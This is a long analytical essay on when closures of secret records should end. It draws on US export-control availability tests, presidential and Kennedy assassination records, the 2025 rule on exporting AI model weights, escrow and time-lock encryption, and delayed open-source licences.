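Reviewers deciding whether a record can still do harm often ask whether the people who might misuse it already have what it contains. Some laws end a restriction once the information or technology is available elsewhere. The French government similarly explained that an intelligence method can lose its operational value once it is revealed. Other laws keep a restriction in force even after newspapers have published the secret. The United States has laws of both kinds.

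### A president's memoirs and a leaked cable

An American president can close certain records, including confidential advice from aides, for up to 12 years after leaving office, according to *Accessing Presidential Records* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A clause of the Presidential Records Act, reproduced by Justia, allows the restriction on a record to end sooner if the former president or the former president's agents have published the record or any "significant element or aspect" of the information in it. The restriction ends once the Archivist of the United States, who runs the National Archives, determines that this has happened. The clause was still in the federal code in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile.

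If a president restricts access to an aide's memo that argued against a war, and then quotes its main argument in a memoir six years after leaving office, the Archivist can end the restriction six years early.

The clause probably exists for fairness. Without it, a former president could quote the flattering parts of a memo and stop historians from reading the rest. The closure lets presidents receive frank advice, and a president who publishes the advice has given up that protection. This would also explain why publication by anyone else doesn't count, since the president gives up nothing when a newspaper obtains and publishes the memo.

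Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009), treats leaks differently. Information does not automatically lose its classification when somebody discloses the same or similar information without permission. The White House gave no reason for this rule, but there are plausible ones. If a leak ended secrecy, any official who disagreed with a classification could cancel it by leaking the information. Readers of a leak also can't be sure that it is genuine or complete. A foreign government may suspect that a leaked cable about its leader is a forgery, and even if it believes the cable is real, it can ignore it in public. An official release removes the doubt and may force that government to respond.

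The rule can produce absurd results, since officials may have to guard a document that anyone can read online. But the order only prevents a leak from opening a document "automatically". A leak can still lead to opening if an official reviews the document and concludes that there is nothing left to protect.

The order treats availability differently when the government itself has released the information. To reclassify information after an authorised release, an agency must meet several conditions, including being able to reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. It could not do this for a document that a million people had downloaded, but a leaked document would still be classified even if a million people had read it.

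If a former president quotes a classified memo in a memoir, the Archivist can end the president's own restriction on the memo. But the Freedom of Information Act still governs access to it, and that law lets the government withhold classified information.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Sometimes a secret becomes public because somebody else discovers the same thing. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and protects the government's own, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Delivering keys safely in advance was expensive for armies and embassies. In 1973 Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. It works because a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but would take impossibly long to recover them from the product. In 1974 another colleague,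 Malcolm Williamson, found a different method, which lets two people agree on a secret key.

GCHQ kept all of this secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers, published the general idea, now called public-key cryptography, along with a method like Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks. Companies built products on both methods, and by the mid-1990s shoppers relied on them to protect credit card numbers on the web. GCHQ did not acknowledge its own discovery until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis had died.

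The mathematics stopped being secret when the Americans published it, but GCHQ's papers also showed that the agency had been several years ahead of public research. A foreign intelligence service could have used this to guess what else GCHQ knew. That is a reasonable argument for some delay after 1976, but a poor one for 21 years, because GCHQ's lead in 1973 became less and less useful for guessing what it could do in 1985 or 1995.

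In 1987, Ellis wrote an internal history of the discovery, which GCHQ released ten years later. He wrote that cryptographers may normally reveal such secrets only after someone has clearly shown that further secrecy would bring no benefit. Rediscovery alone can't meet that standard, because an agency can nearly always think of some remaining benefit.

The delay probably did little harm to the technology, since engineers already had the methods. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson lost most, because they got no public credit for two decades, along with historians, who had the wrong account of who came first. When a secret is already available elsewhere, opening the old record often does little harm, and the benefit is mostly historical rather than practical.

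### How a foreign availability determination works

Export control has a much more detailed test. If a government bans the export of a machine and the foreign buyer can get an equally good one from another country, the ban protects nobody and the domestic manufacturer loses a sale. American regulations therefore allow some controls to be lifted because of "foreign availability". The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, sets out the procedure in *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*.

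Anyone can start the process by sending the bureau evidence that a controlled item is available abroad, though manufacturers who want to sell the item have the most reason to do so. A manufacturer whose licence application is refused has 90 days to challenge the refusal on this ground. If the challenge succeeds, the licence covers only the items, countries and quantities in the application. The Secretary of Commerce can also start an assessment without a request, as can the committees of outside experts that advise the government on particular technologies.

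The bureau then decides whether the evidence is strong enough to justify an assessment. The legal deadlines start only when it makes that decision, so a manufacturer with weak evidence may wait a long time. Once the assessment begins, the bureau announces it and collects information from industry, the Defense and State departments and intelligence agencies. It can recommend lifting the control only if the item meets four criteria.

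| Criterion | What the bureau has to find | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from another country | Sales receipts, shipping documents, an eyewitness who saw it running |
| Foreign source | The supplier is outside American jurisdiction | The manufacturer's name, a list of components and where they come from |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough of the item to make the American control ineffective | Serial production, stocks, spare factory capacity |
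| Comparable quality | The item fits the description on the control list and resembles the American one in key characteristics | A sample, operating manuals, an independent laboratory's comparison |

The key characteristics include what the item does, the technology it uses, its performance, how long it lasts, how easily its owner can maintain it, and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control. For example, the government might control an American laser because armies can use it to guide missiles. A foreign laser of the same power would not be comparable if it failed after an hour in the cold, even though a factory might find it just as useful.

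The quantity that counts as sufficient also depends on the purpose. For "controlled countries", a list that includes Russia and China, a quantity is sufficient if it meets the country's military needs, so that American exports would not add significantly to its military potential. For example, the American control still matters if an army needs 200 lasers and can buy only 30 elsewhere, but one more laser from the United States makes little difference if the army can already buy all 200.

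The Secretary of Commerce makes the decision after considering the bureau's recommendation and the views of other departments. If a manufacturer made the submission, the Secretary must decide within four months of the start of the assessment. If the item is available, the Secretary lifts the national security control or grants the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse the licence. The Secretary must then also lift national security controls on similar but less capable items. A manufacturer can appeal an unfavourable decision.

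The president can override a finding of availability on the ground that lifting the control would harm national security. But the override lasts only six months, during which the government must negotiate with the supplying countries to end the supply. If the talks are making progress, the president can extend the override by up to 12 months. If they fail, the bureau has to lift the control.

An override is much weaker than a patent secrecy order, which an agency can renew every year without limit. The president gets at most 18 months to make the item unavailable again. In most cases the bureau must also publish the reasons for the override and an estimate of what it will cost the economy.

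### How often the test has lifted a control

Manufacturers seem to use the procedure rarely. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's undated paperwork notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, officials expected only two respondents, each spending an estimated 255 hours on the evidence. The notice doesn't say how many submissions succeed, but even if both did, they would free few products.

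The regulations also look neglected. The version in force in June 2026 still lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Romania as controlled countries, although all five are now NATO allies. It also still allows up to four months for review by COCOM, a Cold War group of Western governments that coordinated export controls and disbanded in 1994.

The test has sometimes worked. In 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher lifted controls on selling common desktop computers to the Soviet bloc because other countries were making comparable machines. In 2015 the Commerce Department made a similar finding about a type of machine that etches circuits into silicon, because China had its own manufacturer.

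The numbers may be low partly because the procedure covers only controls that the government imposed for national security. A control with another legal basis, such as foreign policy, can continue even if the item is sold everywhere. The procedure also excludes many encryption products. President Clinton moved these from the munitions list to the ordinary export list in 1996, but exempted them from mandatory foreign availability reviews. Clinton explained in the order that exporting them could do harm even where comparable products were available abroad, and that the government could not discuss their availability in public without revealing secrets.

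Public-key cryptography had been in print for 20 years by then, but the first part of Clinton's explanation is still plausible. A foreign army may have access to good encryption and not use it because the product is obscure or hard to install. If an American company then sells that army a convenient version, the army becomes harder to spy on. The second part is more troubling because it lets the government avoid the test whenever the evidence is secret.

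### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the American government applied similar reasoning to AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those with unpublished weights whose training had taken at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. The bureau used this number as a rough measure of ability because models trained with more computation generally perform better. It exempted models trained with less computation because other countries already had similar ones, so controlling them would achieve nothing.

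The rule exempted open weights. Officials judged that the benefits of publishing them currently outweighed the risks. They knew of no open model that had reached 10²⁶ operations, and they thought the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. Developers could also modify a published model without bringing it under the rule, unless their extra training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher.

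The bureau then tied the control on closed models to the strongest open one. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. Let *C* be the number of operations that a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to train a model as capable as the best open model. The bureau measured capability by combining results from widely used benchmarks. A closed model then needed a licence only if its training had taken at least this many operations:

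**the larger of 10²⁶ and *C***

If *C* were 2 × 10²⁶, a company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If somebody then published a stronger open model that raised *C* to 5 × 10²⁶, the company would no longer need a licence. The closed model would be as dangerous as before, but a thief would have less reason to steal it.

Better training methods usually reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If *C* had fallen with each improvement, models already free of the control could have become subject to it again. The rule prevented this by stating that algorithmic improvements should not lower *C*.

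The threshold's weakness was that it compared training computation rather than the models themselves. The bureau acknowledged that some companies had secret methods that produced more capable models with the same computation. Such a company could train a closed model with fewer than *C* operations that still surpassed every open model, and if *C* was above 10²⁶, the rule would let the company export it freely. A company that used computation inefficiently might need a licence for a model weaker than the best open one.

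A company also couldn't decide on its own that a model was exempt. It had to rely on the bureau's published guidance or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated models, or ask the bureau to classify the model. The threshold could therefore formally change without helping exporters if officials were slow to say so.

Companies would have needed this exemption because the ordinary foreign availability procedure applies only to controls imposed for national security. The bureau formally imposed the weights control for reasons of "regional stability" and anti-terrorism instead.

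*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the rule might push developers towards open release as an "escape hatch", because open weights were exempt. A company that could not get a licence to send weights to one foreign customer could legally publish them for everyone, including the people the rule was meant to stop. Publishing a sufficiently strong model would also free other companies' closed models from the control. Most companies would not give away a valuable product for that reason, but a government or rival that wanted the control to fail might do so.

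The government abandoned the new controls before anyone had to comply with them. Most requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, and on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that officials were told not to enforce the rule and that the bureau planned to issue a replacement. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the bureau did not believe that any existing model met the criteria when it issued the rule, but expected some to do so soon. The threshold is therefore a detailed written precedent, but it provides no evidence of how well such a trigger works.

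Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the government has apparently exempted open weights again, this time from a voluntary White House framework for reviewing AI models. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so its reasons for the exemption are hard to judge.

### Available to whom, as good as what, and on what evidence

Anyone who writes a trigger of this kind has to specify who must already have access. Export officials can answer country by country, because they can license a sale to one country and refuse it to another, but an archive that publishes a record opens it to everyone at once. If the closure protects against terrorists, a foreign army having the same information is not enough to justify opening the record. A single theft is not enough either. The bureau feared that a terrorist group could gain permanent access to a model's abilities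 by obtaining its weights once, but publishing the weights after that would give them to every other group as well.

A rule also has to define what counts as an equivalent. The export regulations do this well by comparing the features that made the item dangerous. An average of benchmark results can miss those features. For example, a closed model might score 90 on a test of hacking and 30 on a test of biology, while an open model scores 60 on both. Their averages are the same, but releasing the closed model would give hackers a stronger tool than they already have. Similarly, a newspaper may have reported that an informant existed, while only the closed file contains the name.

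The harder problem may be deciding what evidence is enough, and who should judge it. The Archivist who compares a memoir with a closed memo can read both and has no obvious stake in the outcome. GCHQ judged its own secret, and its standard put the burden on those who wanted to open it. For AI, the NTIA, an American agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government track the capability gap between open and proprietary models and compare its evidence with specified thresholds. If officials set the thresholds before they know which model will be affected, they have less room to adjust the answer to suit them.

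The standard of proof should also depend on whether officials can correct a mistake. Under the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security can review a finding if it learns that an item is no longer available abroad, and the Secretary can then restore the control. In December 2024, nine years after the finding about etching machines, the bureau imposed new controls on certain etching tools that can help make advanced chips. It could not recall machines already exported, but it could still restrict new sales. A developer that published a model's weights because of a mistaken finding could neither recall existing copies nor prevent new ones.

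## Combining dates and events

Most closure rules combine triggers so that one takes over when another fails. A date applies regardless of what a record contains, an event may never happen or may go unnoticed, and a reviewer may never reach the file. Germany's rule for files about a person, for example, combines the person's death, a substitute date counted from birth, and a minimum of 30 years from the file's creation.

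### Floors and ceilings

A floor is the earliest date on which an archive may open, even if the event that would open it happens sooner. Thurgood Marshall's agreement had no floor, so papers only two years old opened after he died in 1993. If the agreement had closed each paper for at least 15 years, the newest would have opened in about 2006.

A ceiling is the date on which closure ends even if the event has not occurred or nobody has certified it. French medical files have a ceiling of 120 years from birth for patients whose date of death is unknown.

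Under a rule with both, a record opens on:

**the later of the floor and (the earlier of the event and the ceiling)**

Suppose the floor is 20 years and the ceiling 75. If the event happens after 8 years, the record opens after 20. If it happens after 40 years, the record opens then, and if it never happens, the record opens after 75.

A rule can also name two events and open a record after either one or only after both. The choice should depend on whether both events end the same harm. A government's negotiating position loses its value to the other side when the parties sign a treaty or abandon the talks, so the record can open after whichever comes first. Releasing a soldier's medical file that also describes a secret weapon could do two kinds of harm. One ends when the soldier dies and the other when the military retires the weapon, so the complete file should stay closed until both have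 happened.

Whether an archive opens after the first of two events or only after both can change the opening date by decades. If the events are independent, and each takes 20 years on average with the same chance of happening every year, the first happens after 10 years on average and the second after 30.

### Renewal for a limited term

A maximum closure period with no exceptions will open some records that are still dangerous, so governments usually allow exceptions. History News Network's *Draft Order Would Set New Limits on Classification* quotes a draft of President Barack Obama's order on secrecy: "No information may remain classified indefinitely". The draft opened all records after 50 years except those that would identify a confidential human source.

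Another way is to let someone renew the closure for a limited term. The record opens unless whoever wants it closed acts in time and gives a reason, as the French Sénat's committee proposed for records over 75 years old.

The best-known American proposal of this kind came in 1997 from a commission on government secrecy chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. The commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* proposed a law under which information would stay classified for no more than ten years unless the agency recertified that that particular information still needed protection, "based on current risk assessments". After 30 years it would be released unless somebody showed that release would demonstrably harm an individual or ongoing government activities.

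The second limit is stricter than the first because it restricts the kinds of harm that can justify secrecy. An agency could no longer cite national security in general and would have to point to a person or an activity. The limit also works partly like an event trigger, because an agency that relies on an ongoing activity loses its reason for secrecy when the activity ends.

The commission wanted a law because presidential orders had failed to ensure that officials set dates and agencies followed them. Its chapter *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access* explains that several orders had told officials to write a declassification date or event on each document. Many officials resisted, arguing that they would need a "crystal ball", and agencies rarely acted on the dates. In 1982 a new order invalidated the dates set under the previous one, which wasted the work of setting them.

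The proposal had a weakness too, because the agency itself would decide at ten years whether to renew its secrets. If an agency reviews its records every ten years and wrongly renews harmless ones nine times out of ten, a harmless record stays closed for an average of 90 years after the first review at which it could have opened. American patent secrecy orders have the same problem.

Congress weakened the ten-year limit further. Relyea reports in *Managing Secrecy* (1998) that members of both parties introduced a bill in May 1997 with maximum periods of 10 and 30 years. In June 1998 a Senate committee replaced the text. Under the new text, an agency would review information after ten years and could then protect it for another 15. At 25 years the information would open except in "extraordinary circumstances", and anything still closed would be reviewed periodically. The committee also added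 a board to hear appeals but ruled out court review. The bill never became law.

### The Kennedy assassination records

Congress had already combined most of these parts in the *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992*. Without it, congressional records about the assassination would have stayed closed until at least 2029. The Act presumed that every record should open immediately, and let the government postpone this only on "clear and convincing evidence" of a listed harm. Several of these harms end with an event. For example, the Act protected intelligence methods that were still in use or likely to be used again, and informants who were still alive and would be at substantial risk.

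| Part of the rule | What the Act provided |
|---|---|
| Default | The record opens unless there is clear and convincing evidence of harm |
| Certifier | An independent board of five private citizens, whose decisions on executive records the president could overrule |
| Trigger for each postponed record | A "specified time" or "specified occurrence" recommended by the board |
| Ceiling | 25 years after the Act, or 26 October 2017 |
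| Extension past the ceiling | The president certifies an identifiable harm to defence, intelligence, law enforcement or foreign relations that outweighs the public interest |
| Length of an extension | Not stated |

The board could therefore choose a trigger to suit each record, and the ceiling applied if the triggering event never happened or nobody carried out the review. Only the president could extend a closure past the ceiling, and personal privacy alone was no longer a sufficient reason. The Act did not say how long an extension could last.

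The board opened millions of pages between 1994 and 1998. Tens of thousands of documents still had blacked-out passages, according to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of the JFK Releases 2025* (2025). The foundation runs a private archive on the assassination and has sued the government for fuller disclosure.

When the ceiling arrived in October 2017, President Donald Trump extended the closure of some records by six months (White House, *Presidential Memorandum for the Heads of Executive Departments and Agencies*, 2017). In April 2018 he extended it again, to October 2021, though he wrote in the same memorandum that the need for protection "can only grow weaker". President Joe Biden then certified an extension to 15 December 2022 and ordered a review of every remaining redaction within a year (White House, 2021).

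These extensions delayed full disclosure by years, but each had an end date, when agencies had to review the records again. By August 2023 the government had released 15 batches of documents. A deadline with short extensions seems to have led agencies to release far more than they would have unprompted.

Biden then replaced the dates with events. The National Archives' *Agency Postponement Documentation* explains that each agency had to propose a date for opening each record or, if it could not, a date for the next review. The resulting plans instead set what the White House's *Certification Regarding Disclosure of Information in Certain Records* (2023) describes as "event-based or circumstance-based conditions". Biden called this certification the last the Act required.

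Some of the conditions were hardly events. The State Department's 29 records had a review trigger. They would open when the department completed a risk assessment and found a very minimal likelihood of harm, but the assessment had no deadline. The CIA's plan covered 3,538 of the roughly 3,900 documents in all the plans, although the Mary Ferrell Foundation later estimated that only about 2,500 documents still had redactions after the 2023 releases.

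The foundation asked the courts to set the plans aside. In *Mary Ferrell Foundation v. Biden* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the challenge was unlikely to succeed. The foundation had conceded that a president could use triggering events, and the court noted that the section setting the 25-year ceiling contains nothing about further periodic reviews after that limit. The ruling came at a preliminary stage and is not a precedent. But on this reading, a president could turn a fixed ceiling into a closure with no end date with a single certification.

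Trump returned to office and ordered full release in January 2025, which ended most of the remaining closures before the plans had much time to work. That March, the National Archives (2025) made more than 80,000 pages available in under 24 hours. The Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of the JFK Releases 2026* (2026) counts 2,709 documents released by the end of January 2026. By April the foundation knew of only a handful that still had redactions.

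The newly opened passages suggest that agencies were sometimes too cautious. The CIA had withheld more than a page of a 1961 memo in which the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger Jr. complained to Kennedy about how many CIA officers worked under cover in American embassies. Another document still had redactions in 2023, although the government had opened a different copy in full in 1998. However, the foundation chose these examples to support its campaign. Other redactions hid the names of agents and operations, where caution is easier to defend.

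The ceiling also never covered every document. At the start of 2025 the government was still withholding 515 documents in full under exceptions in the Act. Of these, 499 contained tax information, five were under court restrictions and 11 came from donors who restricted access. The donated material includes interviews that stay closed until 2067 and letters by Jacqueline Kennedy with no specified opening condition.

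### The loss from a date and from an event

The earlier example of the best single date can show when adding an event is worthwhile. Records in that example stay sensitive for 20 years on average, and the loss is 9 for each year of exposure and 1 for each year of needless closure. The best fixed date was 46 years, with an expected loss of about 46 per record.

Now suppose the archive opens each record when somebody certifies an event, and that the certification comes exactly five years after the record stops being sensitive. The archive also opens any record still closed after 75 years.

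The ceiling exposes a few records that are still sensitive. Their share is e^(−75/20), or about 2.35 percent, and they stay sensitive for another 20 years on average. The expected loss from exposure is therefore:

**0.0235 × 20 × 9 ≈ 4.2**

If somebody certifies the event, needless closure adds slightly less than 5, bringing the total to about 9. It adds less than the full 5 because the ceiling ends the five-year wait early for a few records.

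If nobody ever certifies the event, the record opens at 75 years. On average it has been sensitive for 19.5 of those years and harmless for the other 55.5. Adding 4.2 to the 55.5 to account for exposure gives about 60.

Let *u* be the share of records whose event nobody certifies. The average loss is then:

**9.1 × (1 − *u*) + 59.7 × *u* = 9.1 + 50.6 × *u***

If 30 percent of records are never certified, the average loss is about 24, roughly half the loss from the best fixed date. The two rules do equally well when 9.1 + 50.6 × *u* = 46, or when *u* is about 73 percent. An event rule can therefore fail for more than half the records and still do better than the best fixed date, as long as a ceiling opens the uncertified records. Without a ceiling, those records would never open, and their loss would grow every year.

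An archive gets most of the benefit of a ceiling even if it can only guess at the right one. With 30 percent uncertified, lowering the ceiling to 46 years increases the average loss from 24 to about 30, and raising the ceiling to 100 years increases the loss to about 29.

If certification comes 30 years after sensitivity ends instead of five, the average loss rises to about 41, which is hardly better than with the fixed date. American spy satellite records opened 22 to 48 years after the programmes stopped. Some were still sensitive for part of that time, but the delay in the example could easily be too short for a real agency.

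Certifiers can also act too soon. Suppose that a tenth of all records open ten years before they stop being sensitive. Each costs 10 × 9 = 90, so the average rises by:

**0.1 × 90 = 9**

The event rule's average loss is then about 33, still below 46. Its advantage would disappear if about a quarter of the records opened ten years early. A smaller share would be enough for records such as an informant's file, where exposure may do all its damage at once.

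These results depend on the certifier doing much better than chance at recognising when sensitivity ends. They also assume that uncertified records are no more sensitive than the rest. If officials fail to certify records mainly because the records are still dangerous, many apparent failures are correct decisions, and opening those records at the ceiling does more harm than the example suggests. An archive could test this by sampling records that reach the ceiling and checking whether and when the event had happened.

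### An independent certifier and published criteria

How often events go uncertified depends largely on who has to certify them. The Assassination Records Review Board, created by the Kennedy records law, treated independence as essential to its work in its final report. Its members came from outside the government and had not taken part in earlier investigations of the assassination. The president could remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty, and the staff answered only to the board.

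An agency that disagreed with the board could appeal only to the president, who could not delegate the decision. The board thought this discouraged weak appeals, because an agency had to use up political influence to bring one. Agencies had to challenge the board to keep a document closed, whereas in most systems requesters have to challenge an agency to get one released.

The criteria mattered too. Agencies complained that providing clear and convincing evidence for each redaction cost too much, but the board refused to accept "national security" or "individual privacy" as a sufficient reason. As its decisions accumulated, agencies could predict how it would treat, for instance, the location of a CIA station. They eventually released thousands of documents without redactions or disputes.

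Published criteria also let outsiders check the certifier's work. Under a plan to open a record when a named officer dies, a historian can find an obituary and ask why the record is still closed. By contrast, nobody outside the State Department can tell whether its risk assessment is overdue.

The board was judging its own success, but it acknowledged a serious flaw in the Act, which gave the board an end date and so let uncooperative agencies try to outlast it. The board lost important staff in its last months because they needed other jobs. In 1998 it warned that nobody would argue for openness if agencies appealed again after it closed. When the ceiling was reached 19 years later, the Archivist could advise the president, but no independent board remained to rule on the agencies' requests. A certifier needs to last at least as long as the closures it certifies, and the board recommended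 that any successor keep working until it and its overseers agreed that the job was finished.

### Escrow

Even an independent certifier has little power if the agency holds the only readable copy and refuses to hand it over. Under escrow, the archive encrypts the record and gives the key to an outside keyholder, with written instructions to release the key when the event happens. If anyone can download the encrypted record, they can read it once the key is released, whether or not the agency cooperates.

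A single keyholder could lose the key, sell it or refuse to release it, so the archive can divide the key among several. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. An archive could make five shares so that any three rebuild the key but any two reveal nothing about it. Each share is like a point on a parabola that encodes the key. Three points determine the parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through two points, so two keyholders cannot tell which one encodes the key.

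Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10 percent chance of losing a share or refusing to use it. The record stays locked only if at least three fail. If they act independently, the chance of that is about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single keyholder. By the same calculation, if each has a 10 percent chance of being willing to leak, the chance that three could open the record early is also about 0.9 percent. Keyholders who share an employer or a government are less independent, so the real risk is higher.

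Escrow still requires judgement, because the keyholders have to decide whether the event has happened. They therefore need the same clear criteria as any certifier. A court may also order them to surrender their shares, as one ordered Boston College to surrender its Belfast interviews. The law would usually prevent an agency from giving outsiders the key to government secrets.

### Time-lock encryption

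If the trigger is a date, mathematics can replace the keyholders. In 1996 Shamir, Ronald Rivest and David Wagner described a time-lock puzzle, which hides a key behind a calculation that takes a long time. To solve it, a computer starts with 2, squares it, divides by a very large number *n* and keeps the remainder, then squares that and repeats the process *t* times. The result is:

**2^(2^*t*) mod *n***

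Each step needs the result of the one before, so the work cannot be divided among many computers to finish it sooner. The archive makes *n* by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can use a shortcut to find the answer almost immediately, so the archive can create the puzzle quickly and then destroy the primes. After that, officials cannot prevent the record from being opened, and there is no known shortcut for opening it early unless someone kept another copy or can work out the primes from *n*.

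The lock requires a fixed number of computing steps, so how long it lasts depends on the computer's speed. At a million squarings a second, a 30-year lock needs about 950 trillion squarings, but computers may become faster. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle designed to take 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019, after about three and a half years of computing. A large quantum computer could open such a lock much sooner by finding the primes. Another practical drawback is that the record opens only if somebody runs the calculation to the end.

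In another method, a group of organisations jointly publishes new keys on a schedule. An archive can encrypt a record so that only the key due on a chosen day will open it. This method follows the calendar much more closely and needs no long calculation, but readers have to trust that enough of the organisations will keep operating and will not conspire to produce the key early.

Neither method can detect an event. Somebody has to attest that a patient has died or that a navy has retired its last ship of a certain class, because no calculation can establish it. An archive can still combine the two methods. It could give shares of the key to five keyholders, who would release the record when the event happens, and put another copy of the key in a time lock set for 75 years. The record would then open after the event or after 75 years, whichever came first. To set a minimum wait, the archive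 could also time-lock the keyholders' shares for the first 20 years.

Such a ceiling would hold even if every keyholder refused to act and the archive had shut down. But nobody could extend the closure if the record still endangered somebody after 75 years, because anyone with a copy of the encrypted file could open it.

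## What developers have promised for old software and retired models

Software companies have been promising to open their old code since the 1990s, mostly through licences, contracts and public statements rather than encryption. They usually wait for commercial reasons, selling the newest version first and letting everyone use it freely once paying customers have moved on.

Schoen, Vasile and Fogel (2024) surveyed the practice for the Open Source Initiative in *Delayed Open Source Publication*. The Initiative publishes the standard definition of open source, which is roughly software whose code anyone may read, change, share and use for any purpose. Sentry, a company that makes its own software open source after a delay, helped pay for the survey, though its authors state that this did not affect their conclusions.

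The survey sorts delayed releases by what triggers them. Some follow a schedule. The makers of the text editor Onivim 2, for example, put each version under an open licence after 18 months. Others follow an event, usually the release of a new version, which opens the previous one. The rest depend on a condition that may never be met, such as raising money or finding a charity to take over the project. North Road, which makes mapping software, promised to open each part of one tool exactly six months after sponsors had pledged enough to fund it, so the wait may never begin.

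Schoen and colleagues found that releasing code on a schedule has become much more common than releasing it after a specified event, and that developers who state a condition for release don't always release the code. They also saw some evidence that delay works best for software that changes quickly, because customers will pay for the latest features only if last year's version is noticeably worse. The makers of Ghostscript, a program for displaying and printing documents, used to open versions that were about a year old. They dropped the delay in 2006 after finding that it made little difference to who paid.

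AI models improve quickly, so releasing old ones after a delay might suit their developers commercially. But opening software code too soon mainly loses a company sales, while publishing dangerous weights too soon puts other people at risk. Past software releases are therefore better evidence of how to make a promise binding than of how long an AI developer should wait.

### The Business Source License

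The best-known schedule is in the *Business Source License 1.1* (2017), which the database company MariaDB wrote for its own product and many others have since adopted. The developer publishes the source code at once. Anyone may read, change, share and test it, but they need the developer's permission to use it in production, meaning to run a real service or business. The developer also names a "Change Date" and the open licence that will apply from then on.

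The open licence takes effect on the Change Date or on the fourth anniversary of that version's first public distribution, whichever comes first. Schoen and colleagues list 16 well-known projects that use the licence. Eight chose four years, four chose three years and one chose two years. The database DragonflyDB chose five years, but unless its developers altered the standard text, each version will still open after four.

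Each version has its own Change Date. The developers of Materialize, another database, use a program that moves the date forward every day, so the newest code is always four years from opening. Older copies keep the date they came with, so a new version does not delay their opening. In a French archive file, by contrast, a recent paper can delay the opening of older ones.

A company can still change the terms for future versions. In August 2023, HashiCorp moved Terraform, a popular tool for managing computer infrastructure, from an open licence to the Business Source License. Other developers objected and started a competitor, OpenTofu, from the earlier code, whose open licence HashiCorp could not revoke.

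According to MariaDB's *Trust and legal*, the code becomes open "automatically". This is possible because users already have copies of it. On the Change Date, the only change is in what they may do with those copies, so the developer doesn't have to upload a file, answer an email or even still exist.

The law may not always honour such a date. In an early draft of the survey, Schoen, Fogel and Vasile (2023) asked whether a dead programmer's heirs, or a company's new owner, could cancel a change of licence that had not yet happened. Creative Commons, a nonprofit that writes licences for creative work, once avoided this problem by having authors transfer their copyright to it. It gave them exclusive use for an agreed period and committed to licensing the work to the public afterwards. An author who changed their mind would no longer have owned the rights needed to stop the public licence.

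The Business Source License would not work the same way for model weights that a developer wants to keep closed. If the developer published the weights immediately and banned production use for four years, anyone willing to ignore the ban could run the model on the first day. If the developer instead kept the weights on its own computers, readers would still have nothing to download when the four years ended.

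### The KDE Free Qt agreement

Qt is a toolkit that programmers use to build windows, menus and buttons. KDE, a volunteer project that makes a free desktop for Linux, came to depend on it in the 1990s, although a company called Trolltech owned it. In 1998 Trolltech and KDE's legal association set up a foundation to protect KDE in case Trolltech stopped publishing free versions of Qt.

The current contract, KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement* (2015), gives the foundation a permanent licence to publish Qt under very permissive terms. The company has already granted that licence and cannot revoke it, but the foundation agrees not to use it until one of these things happens:

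- The company goes 12 months without an important release of the free edition.
- Twelve months pass after the company releases a version of Qt without a matching free edition.
- Twelve months pass after the company publishes new code without making it available under the free licences.
- The foundation's board decides unanimously to go ahead.

The foundation must then give at least three months' notice, and can act only if the problem still exists when the notice ends. For example, if the last important free release came out on 1 January 2027, the foundation could give notice on 1 January 2028 and use its licence from 1 April, unless the company made another such release in the meantime. A trivial update would not be enough, because the contract defines an important release as one with bug fixes, better performance and new functionality, as is normal for software under active development.

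The foundation's board certifies whether the trigger has occurred. According to KDE, the company and KDE each appoint two members, and KDE's members decide tied votes. The people who want the code open therefore have the final say, the reverse of the arrangement for most government secrets. If the company resists, the foundation can ask a court in Oslo to enforce the contract, and the company has already agreed that money would not make up for a breach.

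The promise has also outlasted Trolltech, the company that made it. Nokia bought Trolltech and later sold Qt to Digia, which moved it into what is now Qt Group. Each new owner signed an agreement with the foundation. Under the 2015 contract, the company may not transfer its copyrights to a buyer in a way that defeats the agreement unless the buyer signs too. KDE states that the agreements remain valid after a takeover, merger or bankruptcy.

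Under one clause, the company may drop Qt for certain operating systems, such as Windows, but it must then publish the code specific to that system under permissive terms and stop supporting it for paying customers too. A smaller project, the Poké Classic Framework, has a similar rule. Its code switches to an open licence if the original developer stops running a service based on it.

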